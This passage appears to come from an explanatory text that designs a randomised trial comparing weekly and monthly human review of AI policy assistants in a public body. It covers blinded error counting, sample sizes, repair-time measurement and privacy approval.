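A large organisation could test review schedules in a randomised trial. Suppose a public body has 24 departments, each with its own assistant, documents and reviewer, and all the assistants use the same model. The body could randomly assign 12 departments to weekly review and 12 to monthly review. Every reviewer would get four hours a month, either as an hour a week or as one half-day, so that the trial compared schedules without changing the amount of work.

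The invented company could not run this trial because all its departments use the same assistant. If a reviewer in facilities got an outdated leave policy removed, every other department would benefit too, and the difference between the schedules would disappear. The company could instead randomly assign policy topics to review schedules, so that parental leave might be reviewed weekly and sick pay monthly. Most document fixes would affect only one topic, though a change to the system prompt could still affect all of them.

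The public body would run the trial for six months and count errors in the last two, after the reviews have had time to take effect. Independent readers would draw 200 conversations at random from each department, with names removed. They would judge each answer against the policy in force that day, without knowing which schedule the department followed. Two people would read each conversation separately, and a third would settle disagreements.

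Reading 4,800 conversations twice, at two minutes per reading, would take 320 hours, or about two months of full-time work. If the error rate were 3% with monthly review and 1.5% with weekly review, the readers would expect to find 72 wrong answers in the monthly group and 36 in the weekly group. The trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference this large, provided that nearly all departments had true error rates within 50% of their group's average. Detecting a smaller improvement, from 3% to 2%, would take about 54 departments, or 28 if the readers read three times as many conversations from each.

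The organisers could measure repair time using ordinary policy changes. Whenever a department changed a rule, software would test the department's assistant on it every morning, and the organisers would count the days until the answers were right. If a wrong answer could cost an employee money, they would tell the department immediately and record that they had intervened. They would also track how many employees still used each assistant at the end and how many hours reviewers and builders had spent on it.

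All departments should change models on the same day and keep their alerts for serious errors. The privacy officer and staff representatives would need to approve the reading of conversations before the trial began. The organisers should publish their plan before the draw, and the results whatever they are. If the trial found no clear difference, departments would still learn how large a benefit it could rule out, and might reasonably choose the schedule their reviewers find easier to keep.
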